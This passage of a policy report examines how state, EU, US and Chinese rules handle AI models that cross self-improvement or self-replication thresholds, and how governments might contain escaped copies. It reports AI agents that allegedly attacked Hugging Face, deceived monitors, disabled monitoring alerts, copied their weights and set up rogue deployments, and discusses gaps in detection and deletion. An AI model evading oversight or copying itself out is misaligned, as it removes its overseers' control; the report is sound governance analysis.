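None of California's four definitions covers this, so there is no incident to report. The state might still learn of it because large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the state in writing. If the system crossed the line the day after a summary was sent, the next one might be 13 weeks away. At the four-week pace in OpenAI's example, the developer could build three more generations in that time.

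Even then, the summary might not mention the crossing. Automated AI research is not on California's list of catastrophic risks, so it matters only if the developer concludes that it makes a listed event, such as a model evading control, more likely. A developer that considered its model well behaved could conclude that the research did not raise that risk. The public would not see the summary either way, because the law exempts these documents from public-records requests.

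An employee could still raise the alarm. California protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but nobody has to have been harmed. This is a useful backstop, but it depends on one person's willingness to report their employer.

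The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap, but a developer there needs the state's agreement to send its summaries on a different schedule. New York may be able to close the gap without a new statute. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency in line with the law's purpose. A rule requiring developers to report within 72 hours when a model crosses one of their own thresholds would seem to qualify, although a developer might challenge it in court.

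The EU code mentions self-improvement, self-replication and the automation of AI research as possible sources of systemic risk. It also requires two documents that might warn the AI Office of a crossing in advance, if officials read them closely. Each signatory's safety framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. When a signatory releases a model, it must also give the AI Office a report that outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

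The code is less helpful once the crossing has happened. If the model is already on the market and its abilities change materially, the developer must update its report "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update. It must do this at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. But the model in this example is unreleased, so its own report is not due until the developer puts it on the market. If the developer kept it for research, the report might never be due.

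In the only publicly known crossing so far, Anthropic disclosed its November determination to investors under securities law. It may also have told California in a confidential summary, but no AI law required it to tell the public.

### A model that copies itself outside

Suppose an unreleased model copies its weights to rented servers and starts running there. The developer finds out the next morning. As far as anyone knows, the copy has not hurt anyone.

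In California, the removal of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Whether the developer must report the copy therefore depends largely on how the model got out. If the model falsified logs to hide the transfer from its monitors, it probably meets the fourth definition of a critical safety incident, provided this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it used a network connection that somebody had left open, the developer probably has nothing to report.

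The law sets the threshold for property damage at more than $1 billion. If a copy did $900 million of damage to other companies' computers, its developer could still argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised. The 24-hour rule would not help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly than its reporting rule does, counting the theft or escape of weights if it causes any damage to property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what their employer must report. The legislature could improve the reporting rule considerably by using the broader definition there too, although the rule still wouldn't cover a copy that had not yet damaged anything.

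The EU code explicitly covers self-exfiltration, which it defines as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. A signatory must report such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused it. Under this definition, the developer would not have to wait for proof that the copy was running before reporting.

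The code explicitly covers the entire life of a model, including development before release, and it lists self-exfiltration by name. A signatory that did not report a self-exfiltration would be going against the plain wording of what it signed, even if a court later accepted that the AI Act did not require a report. The signatory would have two arguments for that reading. The code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a copy that had not yet harmed anyone might not count. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

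| | California | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | EU code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model meets a self-improvement threshold; no harm | No incident report; perhaps a mention in the next summary | The same | No incident report; nothing on that model before release |
| Model copies itself outside; no harm | No report, unless it deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | The same | Report within five days |

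Even the deadlines that apply are long compared with how quickly the agents act. The attack on Hugging Face in July lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint. Even if OpenAI had noticed the attack immediately, it could have waited until it ended and still met a 72-hour deadline. American reactor operators, by contrast, have four hours to report a shutdown that follows a breach of a safety limit.

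A report does not oblige the authorities to do much. California's Office of Emergency Services must review it, and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The EU code goes slightly further by requiring developers to include any recommendations they have for the authorities. In the first days after an escape, those recommendations may be the most useful part of the report, because the developer probably knows the model better than anyone in government.

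### What California learned from OpenAI

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, the day after discovering it and sooner than any of these laws would have required. The full extent of the problem emerged later. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. By the time he sued on November 16, OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

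Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI's own account and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The public might not have learned of these incidents if none had led to a public attack. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had reported any of the 80 under SB 53. The state's first annual summary of such reports, with names removed, is due from January 1, 2027.

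The lawsuit's first main claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and by allowing its agents to enter other people's systems. The second is that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

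Beyond the July attack, the complaint alleges that OpenAI models read non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack, while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight.

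The most important allegation for the reporting rules is that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to the complaint quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's report in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring is the only kind of critical safety incident in SB 53 that does not require anyone to have been harmed. If the allegation is true, some of these events may have been reportable, depending on whether they showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

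OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He had earlier said it had notified the affected organisations. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The number of incidents is good evidence that OpenAI's containment was weak, and its openness about them counts somewhat in its favour. But whether it misled the public depends on what its managers knew when they gave their assurances.

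Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A court might count violations in different ways, but if it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The more important remedies are the surrender of profits and a court order to change how the company works. The order would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

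SB 53 allows the Attorney General to collect a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but its enforcement section doesn't mention court orders to change a developer's conduct. That probably helps explain why the state relied on older laws, under which a judge could in principle forbid OpenAI to run certain tests until they were secure. Such an order would be close to a compulsory halt, but it would come months or years after the events that prompted it.

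### Who can order a halt

The table shows what each authority can order and what a developer could continue to do afterwards.

| Authority | What it can order or penalise | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Fines for failing to report or to follow a published framework | Everything, at the cost of the fine |
| A California court | Changes to unlawful practices, if the state wins its case | Whatever the order does not cover |
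| European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model on the EU market | Training, internal use and sales elsewhere |
| US federal government | Restrictions on exports | Training and use within the United States, in most cases |
| Chinese regulators | Suspension of a service offered to the public | Research and internal use |

The state laws could enforce a developer's promise to halt, but only if the promise is in the safety framework that those laws cover. A large developer in California must comply with its own published framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois will allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company that promised in this framework to stop training at a threshold, and then carried on, would be breaking the law. But OpenAI's explicit promise to halt is in its voluntary Preparedness Framework,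 not in the framework it wrote for California. The law therefore gives OpenAI a reason to keep its firmest promise out of the California framework, which the state can enforce most easily.

A developer can also change its framework before a promise in it becomes inconvenient. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not need permission. A $1 million fine is about a millionth of the valuation Anthropic sought in November, so it alone would be unlikely to stop a training run that managers considered essential.

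From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers in the state to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will examine whether the company has followed the law's rules on frameworks, including the duty to comply with its own framework. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An annual audit is too slow to stop a crossing, but it would make it harder for a company to ignore its framework without anyone finding out.

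New York and Illinois have one rule that looks like a licence. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It does not cover what the model can do, so a regulator could not use it to refuse permission for a dangerous model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. A later legislature could add safety conditions to this system without building a new one.

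### The Commission's power over the European market

The European Commission has the strongest explicit power. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also demand information and access to the model to evaluate it. The Commission can take these enforcement actions from August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If a developer refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, a much stronger deterrent than a fine in California.

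The Commission's power to recall a model works best against a dangerous product and is much weaker against either red line. Like any measure that only halts release, a recall would leave a developer in San Francisco free to use the model to build a successor, and it would not retrieve an escaped copy. The threat of losing European customers could still persuade a developer to stop, but the Commission would be relying on commercial pressure rather than direct power over training.

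The Commission also does not have to use this power. Under the Act, it "may" request these measures, and no capability threshold obliges it to. Before requesting them, it can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This could be a good way to make a vague promise to halt enforceable, provided that the Commission knows about the crossing and the developer is willing to negotiate.

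A regulator also needs people who can judge the evidence, because without them it would struggle to challenge a company's own assessment of its research. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the AI Office had excellent staff but far too few of them. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also found that it was nobody's job to track frontier AI development and consider what it meant for the office. The office may have grown since then.

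The code requires each signatory to describe whether, and by what process, outside input, including from governments, influences its decisions to develop, release or use a model. It does not give governments a say in those decisions, and a company could comply by writing that governments have no influence.

### Washington and Beijing

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, including those from tests for self-replication, one of the two red lines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2026, he also cancelled a plan that would have given the federal government power to vet advanced models, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. An executive order now provides for federal review of models before release.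 Because the review is voluntary, officials who found a problem could advise a developer to wait but could not use the review to force a delay.

Export controls are compulsory. In June 2026, the US government reportedly used them, which led Anthropic to disable models. If the reports are accurate, the government can already take a model out of use without new legislation. But export law is designed to control what foreign countries and foreign nationals can obtain, not to stop an American company from training a model at home. Officials could use it to interrupt a service with customers abroad, and perhaps the work of foreign staff. They would also have to justify the controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, which might be easier for a model with dangerous hacking skills than for one that speeds up research.

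China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers whose services could shape public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a lesser one. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

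A self-copying model might fall under China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025. Most network operators must report an incident within four hours if the rules grade it as relatively major or worse. That deadline is much shorter than the American or European ones, but the grade depends mainly on the damage to networks and data. A model that copied itself without disrupting anything might not qualify, and one that crossed the self-improvement threshold in a laboratory would not.

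Chinese authorities may well be able to stop a company informally, since they have considerable influence over domestic firms. The same is true to a lesser extent of the White House, which persuaded six companies to sign its accord in September. But informal influence depends on what officials want at the time, so developers can't know in advance what will happen after a system crosses a red line, and other countries can't be sure that officials will act.

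The lawmakers behind the three American state laws think AI is likely to advance faster than governments can respond. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the developers to jointly negotiate a framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify. They wrote that this would not replace action by states, the federal government or international bodies.

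## Responding to a model that has copied itself

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that "there is no single off switch" once an agent starts copying itself to computers that its developer does not own. Part of the problem is that no party has the legal authority to shut down the copies everywhere they run, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Others could still attribute the copies' actions to the organisation that first deployed the agent, although nobody there would be overseeing them.

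### What developers have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains only administrative measures for autonomous replication, none of which would stop a copy. OpenAI would make replication a tracked risk again, and would then have to set thresholds and prepare safeguards. Until then, the company promises to study the danger, improve its measurements and share summaries where feasible.

The definition also excludes a model that could copy itself indefinitely without causing severe harm. To qualify, a model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and its illegal activities must together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

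OpenAI tracks a capability only if the route to severe harm is plausible, the capability is measurable, the harm is severe, the outcome was impossible with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Copies that nobody can recall seem to fit the last criterion well. The Palisade test has also weakened OpenAI's original reason for waiting, although the company could answer that its cybersecurity thresholds cover such models.

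Other developers promise little more. xAI mentions a temporary shutdown, but it can shut down only the systems it controls. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory still assessed self-replication as a separate risk in the February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, but its framework prescribes suspending development or deployment, which would not stop a copy on someone else's machine either. No leading developer appears to have published a plan for finding and removing an escaped copy. Developers' firmest duty is probably to report such a copy within five days under the EU's code of practice.

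### Whether a copy would last

A response plan matters mainly if escaped copies can survive and are hard to remove. METR raised this concern in a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites for the possibility that future systems could acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down.

The best evidence for the sceptics also comes from METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR examined whether agents inside the companies could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates without anyone's knowledge or permission, and whether they had a motive and an opportunity to do so. It concluded that a small deployment was plausible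 on all three counts, but that the agents could not make one highly robust against security and monitoring. This was not a full audit, because the companies could redact information or withdraw silently, but few outsiders have had comparable access.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in February 2026 leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. A copied model's deployment might therefore be fragile, since a copy that had to keep itself running for months would run into many such errors. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 finding that models struggled to set up lasting copies is consistent with this.

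This evidence quickly became dated. METR itself expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. That shows more persistence than the sceptics might have expected, but OpenAI could respond by cutting off its models' output, which would not stop a copy that had its own weights. In the Palisade test, the models copied their weights, but researchers chose the targets. Neither case shows that a copy could outlast a determined effort to remove it.

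Some copies would also do little harm. Barnett notes that a system might spread widely and still be far from able to cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes a "nuisance rogue", which resists control but poses no serious containment problem, from a capable system deeply embedded in important infrastructure. Between the two he places a short "self-exfiltration window", when a capable model has just escaped but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. If copies are easiest to remove in that window, the sceptics' argument is a good reason to have a plan ready, because responders without one could spend the window working out whom to call.

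### Finding the copy and cutting off its access

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes it. Recovery comes after these two stages. For a model that has copied itself, this involves five practical steps.

| Step | Who could act today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the copy | The developer, or the owner of a machine it uses | Agreed warning signs, and a point at which an incident becomes an emergency |
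| Revoke credentials and access | The developer and any other company that issued them | A way to make every company act at once |
| Trace and shut down the computers | The owner or cloud provider of each machine | An authority with power over all of them |
| Warn cloud providers and other states | The developer, and governments that know of the escape | An agreed channel for urgent warnings |
| Confirm that no copy remains | Nobody, with confidence | A reliable method |

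Detection depends mainly on the developer. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research institute RAND, found that current methods rely on developers' own monitoring and pre-release tests, with limited validation by outsiders. Models with downloadable weights are harder to monitor because people can run and modify them without the developer's knowledge.

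Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a severity scale on which Level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. A shared scale would help a developer and a government agree on how serious an incident was. But the institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, while replication can happen within hours. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. An alarm therefore has to work within minutes to stop the transfer, and the people who receive it need authority to act without first holding a meeting.

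Next, the developer can immediately, and without outside help, cancel the passwords, keys and accounts that gave the model access to the developer's systems. If the escaped agent is only a program that sends requests to a model on the developer's servers, refusing those requests stops it. If the agent has its own copy of the weights, cancelling its access prevents it from returning for more data or computing power but leaves the copy running. The developer can only ask other companies to close any accounts they issued.

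Some of the response could be automatic. Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit breakers" for accidental loss of control, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. If a circuit breaker itself fails, the system should be disconnected, as OpenAI's Control Room already does for research jobs. Against a system that actively resists, he prefers deliberate escalation, in which each measure stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

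If an agent made too many copies of itself while managing a computer service, as in the Shanghai tests, that would probably count as an accident, whereas a model that left to avoid being switched off would count as an adversary. Responders may not know at first which they face, but cancelling credentials takes little effort and makes sense in both cases.

### Shutting down other people's computers

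The response depends on who owns the machines running the copies. A cloud provider can switch off a server in its own data centre, and the owner of a hacked computer can disconnect it. If the copies are in a handful of places and all the owners cooperate, they can shut the copies down without a government order.

Gruetzemacher grades containment measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures are confined to a single facility, Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Each class needs approval from a higher level than the last, and Class 2 needs the highest political authority because the shutdown itself would be a catastrophe. He expects few incidents to stop at two or three data centres, since a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread much further.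 The decision could therefore pass from a company's security team to a national government within hours.

Many governments are not ready to take that decision. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The MP Alex Sobel later proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system threatened a large-scale emergency. The campaign group Control AI backed the amendment, according to Computer Weekly. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

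A power to close data centres would be useful because it would settle who gives the order in Britain. It would not help with copies abroad, and it would be a poor way to reach copies scattered across many small machines. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a different objection, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

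The United States has a similar gap. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, points out that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It adds that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, which would make tracing slow. RAND has rehearsed the decision in an exercise, run four times, in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Such an exercise can show officials which powers they lack, but they would still need to be given those powers.

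China has gone further in its written plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. Listing AI incidents makes officials more likely to prepare for them, but does not by itself establish who has the authority to disconnect which machines.

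### Warning cloud providers and other states

Cloud providers need an early warning because they can act fastest and may be hosting a copy without knowing it. But under the American state laws and the EU code, developers send incident reports to public authorities, who would then have to pass them on. A developer could warn the main providers itself, but it may hesitate because a wide warning would be hard to keep from investors and the press, and would alert criminals that valuable weights were outside the developer's control. Developers and providers could agree in advance on who receives a warning, what it contains and how recipients keep it confidential.

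Governments could prepare without negotiating a treaty. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that the UN Office on Digital and Emerging Technology develop protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. International bodies can activate such protocols without waiting for states to reach a consensus, so this is probably the quickest improvement available. But a protocol for sharing warnings does not give anyone the power to shut down a server in another country, and a state that received a warning would still decide for itself whether to act.

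### Confirming that no copy remains

Responders cannot stop once the copies appear inactive. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment while a copy survives would put them back where they started. He recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until the checks are complete. Keeping containment in place indefinitely or replacing the affected equipment would be more reliable, but he doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the incident had come close to an existential disaster.

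No check can yet confirm that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". It is hard even for a model that never escaped, because ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A developer could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival government, which would have reason to suspect that the developer had kept one. Verification is harder still for an escaped model, because there is no complete list of machines to search.

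Recall also becomes harder as the weights spread. If only the developer has them, a government can monitor the developer's computers, although a copy may have left before monitoring began. If a small group has received or stolen the weights, authorities may be able to stop them from spreading further, but would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model.

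Stopping people or agents from running a finished model is harder than preventing its training, because a model needs far less hardware to run than to train. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. To prevent training, a government could watch a small number of very large data centres, but to prevent the finished model from running, it would have to watch small clusters everywhere. Palisade's researchers expect the problem to grow as self-replication becomes possible on cheaper hardware.

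Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models rather than rely on containing them. He also wants governments to track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These measures would also help after an escape, because responders would know where to look. But they would be intrusive and would miss chips that people had smuggled or bought before the rules took effect.

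His argument is much stronger for a model that could cause a catastrophe than for a weaker one. If a model's weights are already public, as they were in the Palisade test, there is no point in proving that every copy is gone, because anyone can download another. Responders would do better to clean the affected machines and fix the flaws that let the agent in.

### Measures of last resort

If dangerous copies had spread around the world, governments might consider measures that would badly damage their own countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three such measures that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

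The most extreme response is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and nobody can know how well the method would work without trying it. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the data centres, and other nuclear states could mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

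A global internet shutdown would slow the copies' spread and make it harder for them to coordinate. One approach is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other servers store the system's records, so many lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the system. Engineers could instead disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables, which would probably disrupt most traffic. They could not cut every route, because the world has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. A shutdown would also leave the copies in place, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

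The third option is to release specialised AI tools, some to compete with the rogue system for computing power and others to find and delete it. This would do less collateral damage if it worked, but the tools do not exist and might get out of control. Gruetzemacher thinks a program that hunts another AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. He also thinks such tools could not cut off a system's power or network quickly enough to contain it, so he would use them to remove copies after containment.

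Vermeer finds none of the three reliable. If authorities can identify the machines involved, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. Early tracing is especially valuable because it keeps these less destructive options open. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. A single country can begin much of that preparation, but Vermeer's options also depend on other governments. They would need to know in advance what a shutdown would look like and why it would happen, so that they could join in or at least not respond as if it were an attack.

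## The push for an international agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026

A joint halt and a worldwide search for escaped copies would require governments to cooperate, and no treaty obliges them to. Since September 2025, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines has urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, they had agreed to hold talks, set up a channel for warnings and explore a new institution. They had not agreed on a red line for replication or self-improvement, or on what should happen after a developer crosses one.

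### What the Global Call asks for

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on September 22, 2025. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) names the organisers as the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed at first, and by July 2026 there were more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the campaign group PauseAI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed at the launch, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

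The signatories want red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. They do not specify which red lines, but the campaign offers examples and leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

One of the campaign's example red lines would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign attributes this line to the consensus that Chinese and Western scientists set out in the 2024 Beijing statement. Like the line in that statement, it concerns what a system can do. Because it also covers development, a developer could break it long before releasing anything.

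Some models that anyone can download have arguably crossed this line already. Researchers at Palisade and Fudan both got such models to copy themselves in tests. If governments adopted the campaign's wording unchanged, they might face breaches on the first day involving models that nobody can withdraw. Negotiators would probably have to exempt existing models, or limit the ban to models that can copy themselves despite serious security.

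Another of the campaign's examples, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. This at least implies that the response would be to shut the system down. But the principle can only govern how systems are designed, because no developer could comply once a model had escaped.

The campaign wants any treaty to rest on three pillars:

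- a clear list of prohibitions
- verification that auditors can check
- an independent body, appointed by the treaty's members, to oversee how they carry it out.

Together these could establish that a developer had crossed a line, but they do not settle who would then order a halt, how quickly it would take effect, what would happen to the model or when work could resume. The campaign cites OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level as a sign that companies are already putting red lines into practice. That promise is ambiguous about what has to stop, which allowed OpenAI to keep working on Astra in 2026. A treaty that copied the promise would have the same ambiguity.

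Leaving the response to negotiators probably attracted a wider range of signatories. PauseAI and OpenAI's chief scientist might not have signed the same text if it had specified when training must stop. But enforcement consists largely of such details, and the signatories have not yet shown that they agree on this part of their demand, which is the hardest.

### How enforcement would work after a breach

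The campaign expects national governments to do much of the enforcing. Each would turn the treaty into domestic law and set up a regulator to license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. After a breach, the regulator could suspend the developer's licence and, if the law allowed, send officials to its data centres. National enforcement is probably the fastest design, because a state already has authority over companies on its territory. However, the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, so their governments would have to act against companies they regard as national assets.

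An international body could check whether governments were keeping to the agreement. The campaign's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA cannot close a plant, but under its statute, its board reports a country that breaks the rules to the other members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The board reported North Korea in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. An AI agency built the same way would have a further problem, because the United States and China can each veto Security Council action.

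Inspections at short notice would help to establish the facts. The campaign also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any member of the convention can demand an inspection of a site in another member country. The inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and the host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which makes five days in all. A similar rule might work for self-improvement, because much of the evidence would be in months of training records, although a developer could use the five days to delete some of them. The same timetable would be far too slow for an escaping model, which could copy its weights within hours.

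Governments could also cut a developer off from their markets, an idea that goes back to the Beijing statement. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly bars its members from trading in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement. After an AI breach, members could stop the developer from selling its models to their citizens, or stop their own companies from supplying it with chips and cloud computing. A sales ban would have the same weakness as a recall by the European Commission, since the developer could still use the model for its own research. A ban on chips would slow later training runs but wouldn't affect the computers the developer already owned.

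The great advantage of trade measures is that they do not need the consent of the government where the developer is based, so a coalition without the United States or China could use them. One possible member is the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes the machines that chipmakers rely on for the most advanced chips. But using that leverage against an American or Chinese developer would be a very serious step, and a small country would be unlikely to take it alone.

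Supporters of the campaign would rather act before any breach. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, they argue that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. They would require developers to prove before deployment that a system will stay within the red lines, and to rework any system for which they cannot. Lacking that proof would itself be a violation, so a regulator could act while the model was still on the developer's own machines. For self-improvement, developers would have to provide the proof earlier, before their own staff used the model to build its successor.

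### The Finnish-Norwegian statement

On September 21, 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement by world leaders. The statement was partly a response to recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

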